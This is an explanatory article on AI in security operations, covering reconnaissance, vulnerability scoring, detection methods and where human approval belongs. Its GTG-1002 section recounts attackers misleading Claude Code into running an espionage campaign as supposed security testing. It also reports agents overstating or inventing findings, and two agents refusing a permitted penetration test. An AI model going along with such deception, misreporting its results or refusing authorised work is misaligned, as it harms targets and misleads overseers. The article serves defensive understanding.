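# AI in cyber reconnaissance and threat identification, and where people should take over from software

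## The steps from collecting data to taking action

In computer security, reconnaissance means finding out which machines, accounts and weaknesses a network has, whether to defend it or to attack it. Threat identification means judging whether a particular event, file, account, machine or address is part of an attack. Defenders rely heavily on software for both, because even a modest network produces more records in a day than its staff could read. Much of that software now uses machine learning, which derives rules from examples instead of getting them from a programmer. Some of the software can also act on the results by cutting a computer off from the network, disabling an account or blocking an address, with or without a person's approval.

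People in the field disagree about how much of the response they should leave to software. To follow the disagreement, readers need to know the steps between the first record of an event and the response to it, and who or what carries out each one.

### The team and its tools

A large organisation usually gives this work to a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches its systems for attacks and responds to them. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) describes a SOC as a central unit of people, procedures and technology that covers office systems, cloud services and industrial equipment. Its analysts rely on three kinds of software. SIEM (security information and event management) gathers records from many systems and raises alerts. EDR (endpoint detection and response) runs on each laptop or server,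 where it records activity and can block it. SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) carries out prepared responses to alerts, called playbooks.

The words "event", "alert" and "incident" have narrower meanings in this work than in ordinary use. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines an event as any observable occurrence that involves computing assets, such as a login attempt or a software update. An alert is one warning from a detection tool. An incident is a group of alerts that the team judges to belong to one attack. The guide's formal definition of an incident, taken from US law, is wider. It covers anything that unlawfully endangers information or a system, or is about to, as well as breaches of security policy.

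### A laptop in the accounts department

Suppose a laptop in a company's accounts department starts a system tool that its user does not normally run. It then contacts an outside address that nobody in the company recognises, and shortly afterwards the user's account logs in to a file server.

All of this may be innocent. A technician may be repairing the laptop remotely, the address may belong to a new supplier, and people in accounts open files on servers all day. It may also be an intrusion, in which an attacker has taken control of the laptop, runs a tool that came with the operating system, sends instructions from the outside address and has moved on to the server with the user's password. Attackers favour built-in tools because their use looks like ordinary administration. Security staff call this "living off the land", and the Australian Signals Directorate, in *Implementing SIEM and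 SOAR platforms* (2025), warns that it is hard to detect and often succeeds. (The Directorate is the Australian government's cyber security agency.)

Five steps lead from the laptop's first odd behaviour to a response: collection, detection, triage, decision and execution. They adapt the four stages that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) distinguished for automation in general: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and implementing it. Their paper also offered a way to work out which stages to automate and how far. Security work splits analysis into detection and triage because software does most of the detection, while people have traditionally done most of the triage.

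Collection comes first. EDR on the laptop records that the tool started, and under which account. The firewall at the edge of the network records the connection to the outside address, and the server that checks passwords records the login. The SIEM copies all three records to one place. The records can be hard to match because one product labels the sender's address "src_ip" and another "sourceAddress", and their clocks may be set to different time zones. Until someone reconciles these differences, software can't match the three records to the same laptop within the same few minutes.

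Missing records do more damage than untidy ones. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an organisation that forwards records from only ten of its twelve Active Directory servers, the Microsoft servers that manage accounts and logins. If the login from the accounts department passes through one of the other two, its record never arrives, and analysts can trace the activity no further than the outside address. Analysts therefore have to choose carefully what to collect. They cannot collect everything, because most SIEM vendors charge by volume and extra records tend to produce more false alarms. They also need to notice when a system stops sending records, since intruders sometimes delete them to hide their activity.

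At the detection step, software searches the records for signs of attack and raises alerts. A SIEM applies rules written by analysts or vendors and compares activity with a baseline, a description of what is normal on that network. EDR does similar work on the laptop itself, with more detail about which program started which. In the example, EDR might raise an alert about the tool, and the SIEM might raise another about the outside address. The login raises none because the account has permission to use the server. Analysts need at least several weeks to build a baseline and must keep adjusting it as people and machines come and go. If an intruder is already on the network while they build it, the baseline can include the intruder's activity as normal.

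Every detector makes mistakes. A false positive is an alert with no attack behind it, and a false negative is an attack that raises no alert. Three figures help people judge how far to trust a detector. The base rate is the share of all events that are malicious. The false positive rate is the share of harmless events that the detector flags. Precision is the share of flagged events that are malicious. For an analyst with a queue of alerts, precision matters most day to day, because it is the share of those alerts worth investigating.

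Triage means deciding which alerts are real and which need attention first. Nelson and colleagues recommend a quick review to confirm that an incident has occurred and to estimate its severity and urgency. They advise against handling incidents in order of arrival, because teams lack the resources to do so. An incident's priority should depend on factors such as the importance of the machine, the data at stake, how far the attack has advanced and how easily the organisation could recover. By these standards, the laptop alone is a medium priority. The login to the file server makes the incident much more serious, since it may mean the attacker has already moved from one machine to another.

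To find that out, an analyst has to connect the records. She queries the SIEM for everything the laptop and the account did that day, looks up the outside address in threat intelligence (shared information about known attackers and the machines they use), checks whether the IT department had scheduled work, and may phone the user. Sasha Slankamenac, who leads AI work at the technology firm Dariel, told IT-Online that an analyst can spend most of an hour gathering information before making a judgement. SOAR can run the routine look-ups. An AI agent (a language model that uses connected tools to plan and take several steps toward a goal) can do more of the gathering and give the analyst a summary with the evidence attached.

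The volume of alerts makes such help attractive. Mohsin and colleagues cite a study in which SOC teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and left 67% of them unexamined, though that average depends heavily on what each team counts as an alert.

Then someone, or something, has to decide what to do. For the laptop there are four possible responses, in rising order of consequence:

- isolate the laptop, which leaves one person without a working computer until someone reconnects it;
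- disable the user's account, which locks that person out of email, the payroll system and whatever else the account opens, on any machine;
- cut off the file server, which stops the work of everyone who depends on it;
- strike at the outside address, which means interfering with a machine that belongs to somebody else, possibly a bystander whose computer the attacker has taken over.

Some teams delay containment to learn more about an attacker, and steer the attacker into a sandbox, an isolated environment set up for observation. Nelson and colleagues want the legal department to discuss this first, and they warn that the delay can be dangerous because the attacker may gain further access or compromise other systems. They also suggest that teams consider how long a containment measure should last. For example, a team might have to remove an emergency workaround within hours and a temporary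 one within two weeks. Much of the information relevant to the decision isn't in any log. An analyst who knows that the accounts department is closing the books this week will think harder before cutting off its file server.

In the execution step, an analyst or SOAR carries out the chosen response. An analyst can do this by hand, for instance from the EDR console. SOAR sends commands to the other tools, so that EDR isolates the laptop, the account system revokes the password or the firewall blocks the address. SIEM software is not involved unless the vendor has combined it with SOAR.

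### Reading, changing and the place of the person

Collection, detection and triage consist mainly of reading data. Execution consists of state-changing actions, which alter a system. A mistake in reading wastes an analyst's time or lets an attack go unnoticed, but a mistaken state-changing action directly interrupts someone's work. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that a badly configured SOAR platform may treat normal behaviour as an incident and isolate the user or system, which can disrupt services. The distinction between reading and changing is not always clear, though. When software wrongly closes an alert as a false positive, it alters no laptop or server, but probably nobody will look at the alert again.

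A state-changing action, such as isolating a laptop, has a human in the loop if the software cannot take it until an analyst approves. It has a human on the loop if the software acts by itself while an analyst watches and can stop or undo the action.

The same phrases appear in the debate over weapons. Human Rights Watch, in *Losing Humanity* (2012), sorted robotic weapons into those that fire only on a human command (human in the loop), those that fire under an operator who can override them (on the loop), and those that need no human input (out of the loop). It added that a weapon with a human on the loop is effectively out of the loop if the supervision is limited enough. For example, according to the military analyst Peter W. Singer, the operator of a US system for shooting down incoming rockets and mortar shells had half a second to override it. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026)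 traces the vocabulary's later spread to AI governance generally and to US nuclear policy, where the White House prohibits agencies from using AI to remove the human in the loop from actions critical to a president's decisions on nuclear weapons.

The phrase "human in the loop" has lost much of its meaning among security products. D3 Security, itself a vendor, complains in *What Is Human in the Loop?* that the phrase means a genuine approval step at one company and a perfunctory sign-off after the fact at another. A person who signs off on an isolation that has already happened is at best on the loop. A SOC can use different arrangements for different tasks. Mohsin and colleagues propose five levels of autonomy, from manual to fully autonomous, and match the level to each task's complexity and risk. For example, a team could let software isolate laptops under supervision but require approval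 before it disables an account.

### Automatic blocking, old and new

Security software acted without a person's approval long before language models existed. A conventional firewall applies fixed rules and refuses any connection that breaks them. Intrusion detection began as an aid to human reviewers. In 1980 James P. Anderson outlined tools for reviewing records of user activity, and in 1986 Dorothy Denning published a model that influenced many later systems. Intrusion prevention systems went further, since they sit in the path of the traffic and can drop whatever matches a known attack. Antivirus programs quarantine files, and SOAR platforms have run playbooks for years.

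Official guidance treats much of this as routine. Nelson and colleagues suggest that organisations consider letting their tools automatically quarantine malicious software and move infected computers to an isolated network. They extend the suggestion to internet providers, which could act for a customer against large floods of hostile traffic. They also want human responders to be able to choose containment measures themselves.

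In all these cases, a person set the condition and the response in advance. For example, a playbook might isolate any laptop on which EDR finds known malware. No such rule covers the accounts laptop, because the tool belongs on the machine, the address isn't on any list and the account is allowed to use the server. Mohsin and colleagues list this rigidity as a weakness of SOAR, whose predefined rules often fail to adapt to new attack patterns.

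A model trained on past activity can score the combination of tool, address and login as highly unusual even if no analyst ever wrote that combination down as a condition. AI agents can also choose the response. The Australian Signals Directorate, in *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026), describes agentic AI as systems that plan, decide and act toward a goal, even a loosely defined one, and adapt their behaviour to the results. Given the laptop's records, an agent could fetch the server's logs, find that the account had begun copying payroll files, disable the account first and isolate the laptop afterwards, even if no playbook contained that sequence. Because these systems can choose actions that nobody wrote down for the case, Slankamenac insists in IT-Online that someone decide, before switching one on, what it may do without approval.

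Where to put that limit depends on how fast attackers move, how often software identifies them correctly, how well people check its findings, and how much harm a wrong response does. There are three views. The first is that software should contain attacks without waiting for a person because, as the law firm Gilbert + Tobin argues, a defence that needs human approval gives up its advantage in speed. The second is that software should only gather and analyse information, and a person should carry out every response. Petrillo (2026), in *AI in the SOC*, comes close to this view, favouring AI that supports analysts who stay accountable for decisions. The third is that the limit should depend on the consequences of each action, so software might isolate the laptop by itself but would need approval to cut off the file server.

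## How AI is used for reconnaissance

Analysts can't judge whether a laptop in the accounts department is behaving oddly until they know that it exists, what runs on it and which other machines it can reach. They learn this through reconnaissance, and attackers often use the same tools to do their own.

Passive reconnaissance means reading data that already exists, such as firewall records or a public list of software flaws. It cannot disturb the system under study, but it misses anything that has left no record. Active reconnaissance means sending something to the system, such as a connection request, and reading the reply. This finds more but carries some risk to the equipment.

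### Finding machines and recognising what runs on them

Organisations' equipment inventories fall out of date. A developer leaves a test server running after a project ends, or a contractor plugs in a camera. Nobody installs security updates on unrecorded machines, so they make easy targets.

Software can passively find many of the devices missing from an organization's inventory. Switches and firewalls keep flow records, short entries that show which address contacted which other address, when, and how much data passed. The software collects every address in these records, works out which ones belong to the same device, and filters out the devices already in the inventory. A person then has to explain the remaining devices.

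Machine learning can help identify unrecorded devices on a network. A model trained on traffic from known devices can learn that printers receive data from many laptops and seldom start a connection, while cameras send a steady stream to one recorder. If an unrecorded device behaves like a camera, an analyst can ask the building managers about it before opening an investigation. The method fails for devices that send no traffic or whose traffic never passes a sensor. An active scan finds some of these devices by sending a request to every possible address and recording which ones respond.

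The next task is to identify the services on each machine, which are programs that wait for other machines to connect, such as those that run a web site, file share or remote login. Scanners compare each service's port number, the text of its reply and finer details, such as the order of the fields, with a library of known products. If an administrator has removed or altered the text, a machine-learning classifier can still suggest a probable match from the other details. A language model can read an unfamiliar login page and suggest which product it belongs to.

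Mistakes at this point cause later errors, because the software then looks up known flaws by product and version. For example, some suppliers repair a flaw without changing the version number, so a scanner that relies on the number will still report the flaw.

### Ranking weaknesses by the chance of exploitation

The look-up usually returns more flaws than a team can repair. The public list of known flaws, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), gained 25,068 entries in 2022. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) cites research on hundreds of companies in which the median repair rate was only 15.5% of open flaws a month.

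Teams have long ranked flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10. But attackers ignore most flaws, including many severe ones. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) therefore estimates how likely attackers are to try each flaw. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, runs both systems. CERT/CC's *EPSS → SSVC Intro* defines the EPSS score as a daily estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that exploitation activity will be observed over the next 30 days. (CERT/CC is a US centre that coordinates the handling of newly reported flaws.)

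EPSS is trained on records of past attacks. For its third version, Jacobs and colleagues began with 192,035 published flaws. Their partners supplied records from intrusion detection systems and honeypots, which are decoy machines set up to attract attacks. Between July 2016 and December 2022, these systems recorded 6.4 million combinations of a flaw and a day on which somebody tried to exploit it, but these involved only 12,243 flaws, or 6.4% of the total.

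The team trained the model to predict the outcomes in those records from 1,477 features of each flaw, including its age, its vendor, its CVSS ratings, keywords from its description, the number of recent mentions on Twitter, and whether anyone had published working attack code. The model uses XGBoost, a method that builds a long series of small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the trees before it.

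The finished model produces new scores every day as the features change. In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) trace one flaw, CVE-2025-68613, whose score rose from 0.035 a week after publication to 0.638 after thirty days. The following March, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue.

An EPSS score of 0.05 means a 5% chance that someone will try to exploit the flaw on some system, anywhere, not a 5% chance of an attack on a particular company with the flawed software. Lloyd Evans explains this in CMS's *Assessing vulnerability risks with the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2023), a guide from the US agency that runs Medicare. The attempt may also fail, since the sensors record attempts whether or not they would have worked on a well-protected server. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing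 Signals* (2025) adds that EPSS does not account for local defences or the damage an attack would do. FIRST itself, quoted in Risk Based Prioritization's *Introduction to EPSS*, advises that evidence of actual exploitation should override the score.

A flaw's score can also change when the threat has not. According to cvelogic's *CVE-2026-5213*, a page that tracks a single flaw, that flaw's score rose from 0.04% to 0.71% on 15 June 2026. FIRST began publishing scores from version 5 of the model that day, which probably explains the jump. A team that repairs everything above a fixed threshold would need to recheck that threshold after such a change.

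#### How well the ranking works

*Introducing EPSS v4*, from Empirical Security, the company that trains the model, reports that EPSS could greatly reduce the number of flaws a team has to repair. It compares EPSS with a policy of repairing every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more. That policy covers 74.6% of the flaws that attackers try in the next 30 days, but a team has to repair 50.7% of all flaws, and only about 6% of those repairs concern a flaw that attackers try. With EPSS, a team could cover roughly as many exploited flaws by repairing 6% of all flaws, and 47% of those repairs would concern a flaw that attackers try.

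EPSS version 5 outperforms version 4, according to *EPSS V5 Is Here* by Empirical Security, which sells support for EPSS. Version 5 scored 0.633 and version 4 scored 0.514 on the same data, using a measure where random guessing would score about 0.025 and a perfect ranking 1. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* notes that FIRST does not share the underlying data, model or code, so outsiders can test the scores but can't inspect how the model calculates them.

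Martinuz and Ceravolo compared version 4 of EPSS with CVSS. They took 38,368 flaws published between March and December 2025, reconstructed each flaw's scores as they stood thirty days after publication, and listed the top 5% under each system. Over the following 180 days, CISA listed 40 of the 38,368 flaws as exploited. The EPSS list included 16 of them and the CVSS list included five. CVSS gives so many flaws the same score of 9.8 that a tie-breaking rule decided most of its list, but no other way of breaking the ties would have put more than nine of the exploited flaws on it.

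The advantage disappeared in a smaller group from the first quarter of 2026, where CVSS caught four of 11 flaws and EPSS three. This second result is weak evidence either way, because there were so few cases and ties could have given CVSS anything from one to five. The 2025 result is stronger evidence, though EPSS did worse in it than in the developers' figures. Both systems missed 21 of the 40 flaws, and fewer than 1% of the flaws that EPSS selected entered the catalogue in the period. Part of the gap arises because CISA lists far fewer flaws than the sensors behind EPSS detect. The test also excluded 92 flaws that CISA had already listed by the thirtieth day, so it didn't measure how well either system identifies the flaws whose exploitation comes to light fastest.

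Scoring systems can disagree about which flaws are most urgent. *Predictive Exposure and Cryptographic Readiness* (2026) cites Koscinski and colleagues, who compared four systems on 600 Microsoft flaws and found only five that appeared in every system's top 100. Severity and likelihood are different quantities, and a team needs both, as well as knowledge of its own network, to decide what to repair first.

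### Linking small weaknesses into a path

An intruder often has to combine several weaknesses to reach anything valuable. A careless setting, an overly broad permission and a minor flaw may each look harmless alone but together open a route to the payroll files. An attack-path graph shows such routes. Each node is a machine, an account or a starting position, and each arrow shows how someone who controls one node could take control of the next. Software can draw much of the graph from the inventory, known flaws, permissions and firewall rules. AI is useful because it can compare far more combinations of weaknesses than an analyst could, including weaknesses from different systems.

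Take a graph with four nodes: the internet, the accounts laptop, a public web server and the file server. The attacker starts on the internet and wants the file server. Each arrow carries the probability that an attacker who has got as far as its start will manage the step (the numbers are invented):

- from the internet to the laptop, 0.4;
- from the laptop to the file server, with an administrator's password saved on the laptop, 0.5;
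- from the internet to the web server, 0.2;
- from the web server to the file server, through a permission that is too broad, 0.6.

The probability that a route succeeds is the product of the probabilities of its steps. The route through the laptop has a probability of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, and the route through the web server has a probability of 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. If the two routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.20) × (1 − 0.12), or about 0.30.

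A team that ranked the four weaknesses separately would start with the web server's permission, because its probability, 0.6, is the highest. The table compares fixing that permission with removing the saved password, assuming the team has time for only one repair and that either repair would cut its step's probability to 0.1.

| | Before any repair | After narrowing the web server's permission | After removing the laptop's saved password |
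|---|---|---|---|
| Route through the laptop | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Route through the web server | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| At least one route succeeds | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

Removing the password does more good, even though its step had the lower probability. It also changes the ranking, because the route through the web server is now more likely and the broad permission is the next thing to fix. The team therefore has to recalculate after each fix.

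The calculation is only as accurate as the step probabilities, which are hard to get. An EPSS score can't be used directly as the probability on an arrow, because it estimates the chance that someone in the world will try to exploit a flaw, not the chance that an attempt on this machine will succeed. A saved password has no EPSS score because it isn't a published flaw. The routes also may not be independent. If the same stolen password opened both the laptop and the web server, an attacker who had it could use either route. The ranking of the routes is therefore more trustworthy than the percentages, though a change in one doubtful probability may reverse the ranking.

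### AI agents and human testers on a live network

Penetration testers do all of this work when they break into an organisation's systems, with its permission, to find and report weaknesses. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested ten professionals and several AI agents on the computer science networks of a large research university. The networks had about 8,000 machines in 12 subnets, seven of them publicly accessible, and remained in ordinary use throughout the test.

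The researchers built one of the agents, ARTEMIS. A supervising model divides the work among sub-agents, and a separate module checks each finding before ARTEMIS submits it. Up to eight sub-agents ran at once. Each professional received $2,000 and agreed to work for at least ten hours. ARTEMIS ran for sixteen hours, but the researchers counted only the first ten.

The better of the two versions tested combined models from several developers. It submitted 11 findings, nine valid and two false, and came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. The other version used only OpenAI's GPT-5 and came seventh, with six valid findings out of 11. Most of the professionals submitted no false findings.

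Lin and colleagues say in their abstract that some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour, against $60 for a professional. The $18 version came seventh, while the version that came second cost $59 an hour, about the same as a person. The $18 and $59 figures cover only the fees for using the models and leave out the researcher who watched each session.

ARTEMIS's second place also depended on the scoring, which added points for technical difficulty to points for severity. Two professionals each made 13 valid findings, more than either version of ARTEMIS, but one of them came fourth because that person's findings were technically simpler. The winner had done a lot of external reconnaissance before the test officially began.

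The other agents did much worse than ARTEMIS. Two refused the task, one stalled early in its reconnaissance, and the rest finished behind most of the professionals. Some ran on the same models as ARTEMIS, so the software around a model greatly affects how well an agent performs.

ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with a default password when the server had only sent it back to the login page, a mistake that a person looking at the screen would be unlikely to make. It also had trouble with graphical interfaces and missed a serious remote-control weakness that eight of the ten professionals found. But it did better on an older server, where the professionals gave up because their browsers would not open the outdated management page. Both versions of ARTEMIS reached the page with typed commands and found a weakness that none of the professionals found.

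When the researchers gave the GPT-5 version hints about four weaknesses it had missed, it found each of them at least once. They concluded that it mainly had trouble noticing weaknesses, since it could usually exploit one when it was shown where to look.

Lin and colleagues had too few participants for meaningful statistical tests. Penetration tests normally last one or two weeks, so the ten-hour limit may have favoured a system that can pursue several leads at once. The university's defenders also knew about the test and let through actions they would normally have blocked. But the models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably find more.

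### The GTG-1002 campaign

Attackers have used agents in the same way. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic calls the group behind it GTG-1002 and says that the Chinese state sponsored it. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and misled it into treating the work as legitimate security testing.

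People chose the targets. Claude then mapped the networks, catalogued hundreds of services, picked out valuable systems such as databases, and looked for weaknesses and tested them. It often did this for several targets at once. After a break-in, it collected passwords, worked out which systems each one opened, sorted stolen data by intelligence value, and kept records that let another operator take over. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

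The operators kept three decisions for themselves:

- whether to go from reconnaissance to active exploitation;
- whether to use stolen passwords to enter further systems;
- which data to take and keep.

These reviews were short. In one sequence Anthropic describes, an operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing one to four hours of Claude's work. The attackers therefore checked the work at a few points and supervised it very little in between.

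They also had to check Claude's output, because it frequently overstated findings and occasionally invented data. Some passwords it reported obtaining did not work, and some discoveries it presented as critical were public information. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. ARTEMIS's false login was a similar error, so defenders who use agents for reconnaissance should expect to check the agents' output too.

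Outsiders can verify little of Anthropic's account. The blog post *Anthropic's AI attack story the big lie* criticizes the company for publishing no indicators of compromise, the addresses, domain names and file fingerprints that other defenders could look for in their own records. The post is polemical, but Anthropic's document does omit these indicators. They would help others establish that the intrusions took place, but not how much of the work Claude did, because that estimate comes from request volumes and activity patterns that only Anthropic can see.

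Anthropic also has a commercial interest in this account, which it ends by urging security teams to adopt AI for defence. The parts about human approval and invented findings are easier to believe because they make its model look less capable.

### Where reconnaissance turns into action

Passive reconnaissance only reads data, but active reconnaissance can also affect the systems it examines. Every request makes the other machine do some work, and a scan of a large network sends many requests. Lin and colleagues warn that large scans can degrade critical services much as a deliberate flood of traffic does. Industrial controllers and other simple or old devices are more fragile, and some stop working when they receive a message their designers did not expect. On a factory floor, a scan meant only to list the equipment could halt a production line.

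A tester may suspect a flaw from a version number, but often the only convincing way to confirm it is to exploit it. A tester who thinks that outsiders can run commands on a server proves it by running one. If the weakness is in a database, the test itself may alter or delete records. In the university study, participants who exploited a weakness earned full credit for the difficulty of doing so, while those who only showed that the necessary conditions were present lost a few points.

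A rule that requires approval "before exploitation" can still allow the first use of a weakness to go unapproved. GTG-1002's operators had such a rule and gave their approval before the break-in, but by then Claude had already prepared an attack on the weakness and confirmed from the target's response that it worked. A defender who wants to approve the first use has to require approval for the test that confirms the weakness.

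Authorised testers usually get their main approval before they start, by agreeing with the owner which systems they may touch and which actions are off limits. At the university, the scope was the 12 subnets, and the rules forbade destructive or excessively disruptive actions. Within those limits, the professionals and the agents could scan and exploit without asking about each step. The scope also matters legally, because the law on unauthorised access applies outside it, and AI agents have already entered real companies' systems during tests.

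Lin and colleagues added live supervision for the agents, which they describe as unreliable and brittle. A trained student watched every agent session and could stop it by ending the program, shutting down the computer or cutting its network connection. A member of the university's IT staff watched the network for signs of trouble. Most of the work therefore had a human on the loop. IT staff were in the loop only for actions that the university's defences flagged and would otherwise have blocked, which they approved by hand.

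No agent left the permitted scope or did anything unsafe. But the test involved only a few agents, each with its own watcher, and a company that scanned its network every night could hardly afford that much supervision. Without a watcher, an agent could still read existing records and run light scans on sturdy equipment. It would need a person's approval before probing fragile devices or exploiting a weakness to confirm it.

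## How machine learning identifies threats

Once defenders know which machines they have and what runs on them, software has to identify which events on those machines belong to an attack. It mostly uses four methods: classifiers, anomaly detection, correlation and language models. Large products combine several of these, usually running the language model last because it costs far more per decision. The methods make different mistakes, so knowing which one raised an alert gives an analyst some idea of how the alert could be wrong.

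### Classifiers trained on labelled examples

A classifier sorts program files, network connections or alerts into categories that people have defined in advance, such as "malicious" and "harmless". To train a file classifier, engineers start with many thousands of files that analysts have labelled. They describe each file with numbers that represent features such as its size, the system functions it uses and the layout of its header, which tells the operating system how to load it. Training software then adjusts the model until its answers match the labels as closely as possible. Some models read a file's raw bytes instead, so engineers don't have to choose the features.

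The output is a score between 0 and 1, and the team has to decide how high a score justifies an alert. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, base that threshold on the cost of each kind of mistake. If an item is malicious with probability p, closing it has an expected cost of p × C_miss, where C_miss is the cost of a missed attack. Passing it to an analyst has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, where C_false is the cost of a wasted investigation. Passing it on is the cheaper choice when

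p ≥ C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If missing an attack is ten times as bad as investigating a harmless item, the threshold for investigating an item is 1/11, or about 0.09. An item that is very probably harmless can therefore still be worth investigating. The formula works only if the scores are true probabilities, so that about one in five items with a score of 0.2 is malicious. Raw scores are often inaccurate as probabilities, so engineers calibrate them by adjusting them against another set of labelled items.

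A classifier that analyses events might help with the accounts laptop, but only if its training data included similar intrusions, correctly labelled. A file classifier would not help, because the tool that started there is a genuine part of the operating system.

Classifiers can also learn misleading patterns from correctly labelled data. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) trained several models on 184,103 Windows programs. One of them, MalConv, which reads raw bytes, caught 99.9% of the malware at a threshold that flagged 0.1% of the harmless files. Canale then excluded harmless programs built with Microsoft's compiler from the training data and tested the model on them. At a score threshold of 0.5, MalConv flagged 29.9% of these programs, compared with 0.09% of harmless files from familiar compilers. It had apparently learned to recognise the output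 of particular compilers, which happened to correlate with the labels in its training data. A model that used structural features of the files was affected much less and still caught 99.2% of the malware at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

The same problem exists on other systems. In Canale's Linux collection, 61% of the harmless programs were built with a certain option, but fewer than 1% of the malicious ones were. A model could score well on that collection by checking for this option, which has nothing to do with what a program does.

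### Anomaly detection against a baseline

Anomaly detection needs no examples of attacks. Its input is a record of ordinary activity, from which the software calculates a baseline for each user, machine or program. The output is a measure of how far new activity departs from that baseline. The simplest such measure is the standard score:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is today's value, μ is the average of past values and σ is their standard deviation, a measure of how much they usually vary.

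Suppose the laptop user's account logged in to the company's servers 5, 7, 10, 8, 11, 6, 8, 10, 6 and 9 times over ten working days. The average is 8 and the standard deviation is 2. The table gives the scores for three later days. The system raises an alert at a score of 3.

| What happens that day | Logins | Standard score | Alert? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder's script uses the account to open one server after another | 17 | (17 − 8) / 2 = 4.5 | Yes |
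| The user closes the quarter's books | 17 | (17 − 8) / 2 = 4.5 | Yes |
| The user works normally and an intruder logs in once with the stolen password | 9 | (9 − 8) / 2 = 0.5 | No |

The software gives the same score to an intruder's script and to harmless activity at the end of a quarter, so changing the threshold would not separate them. It also misses an intruder whose activity does not stand out.

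Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson argued in *Outside the Closed World* (2010) that machine learning is much better at recognising things that resemble its earlier examples than at finding things it has never seen. A spam filter works because it has learned from plenty of both spam and ordinary mail. An anomaly detector has only examples of normal traffic, so it can report only that something differs from them. Traffic on real networks varies so much that harmless activity constantly looks unusual, and an analyst still has to work out what each departure means. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research since 2015, likewise concludes that methods trained without labels can't distinguish a new threat from a new but harmless event.

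Canale ran baselines on 58 days of real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which included known intrusions by a team of testers. The baselines flagged a login as new about 32,000 times a day, because staff were always logging in to machines they had not used before, and the testers' logins looked the same. Canale's detection systems found the testers only once while staying within the experiment's limit on false alarms.

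Narrower baselines can help. Canale also built a simulated company with 200 employees and about 415,000 recorded events a day, modelled on published descriptions of Google's systems. Most of the detectors missed thefts in which an intruder copied data in bulk from a single system. Canale then added a baseline for each account, each database table and each hour of the day, which caught 29 of the 39 thefts without any extra false alarms. A version that ignored the hour raised alerts about nightly backups. These results somewhat overstate how well the method works, because Canale designed the baseline after seeing which attacks the others had missed. Narrow baselines also take longer to become reliable, because each average is based on less data.

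### Correlation of related alerts

Correlation joins warnings that share a machine, an account or a period of time, so that software can analyze them together. This is useful in cases like the accounts laptop, where the tool, the outside address and the login were each easy to explain away. Correlation uses the output of other detectors, including signals too weak to raise an alert by themselves. It needs little training beyond a count of how often each detection rule fires on an ordinary day, although some versions also learn from past incidents. It groups the related alerts into an incident and lists them in chronological order.

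The software first looks up who uses the laptop. The inventory links the laptop to the user's account, and the login record links that account to the file server, so all three signals involve the same small group of machines and accounts.

The software then has to combine the signals into one level of risk. Canale used a formula called noisy-OR, which treats each signal as an independent chance that something is wrong:

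new risk = 1 − (1 − old risk) × (1 − weight of the new signal)

With invented weights of 0.3 for the tool, 0.4 for the address and 0.3 for the login, the risk rises as follows:

- after the tool starts, it is 0.30;
- after the laptop contacts the address, it is 1 − 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.58;
- after the account logs in to the file server, it is 1 − 0.42 × 0.70, or about 0.71.

Canale's system raised an alert at 0.7, so together these signals would have been just enough to trigger one, though none came close alone. A rule that fires on dozens of harmless laptops every day should carry little weight. When Canale reduced the weight of such rules, false alarms in the simulation fell from 290 a day to 30, and the system still found the same share of attacks.

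Risk must also fall over time, or every machine would eventually look dangerous. Canale halved it every six hours. If the intruder had waited six hours before using the password, the risk would have dropped from 0.58 to 0.29, and the login would have raised it to only 0.50. A longer halving time would catch that intruder but also produce more false alarms. When Canale lengthened it from one hour to 24, false alarms rose from about 10 a day to 120.

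Correlation helps most when an attack crosses several systems. In Canale's simulation, detectors could pass part of a signal's weight along the links between machines and accounts. With a limit of ten false alarms a day, this raised the share of cross-system attacks found from 62% to 81%. For attacks confined to one system, the gain was only three percentage points.

The typical failures are missing links and misleading ones. If the inventory does not record who uses the laptop, the laptop's alerts and the account's alerts end up in separate incidents, each with half the evidence. Removing the inventory from the simulation produced 64% more false alarms. Links can mislead when many people share a machine. The whole accounts department uses the file server, so software that followed every link through it could treat everyone there as suspicious because of one laptop. Canale stopped signals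 from spreading through anything with more than 150 links.

### Microsoft's Guided Response

Vendors seldom publish how their detection products work. One exception is Copilot for Security Guided Response, whose design Freitas and Gharib (2024) describe in detail in *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security*. Microsoft launched it in April 2024 as part of Defender XDR, a product that collects alerts from laptops, email, cloud services and other sources. Defender groups related alerts into incidents. Every 15 minutes, Guided Response processes new and changed incidents and makes three kinds of recommendation.

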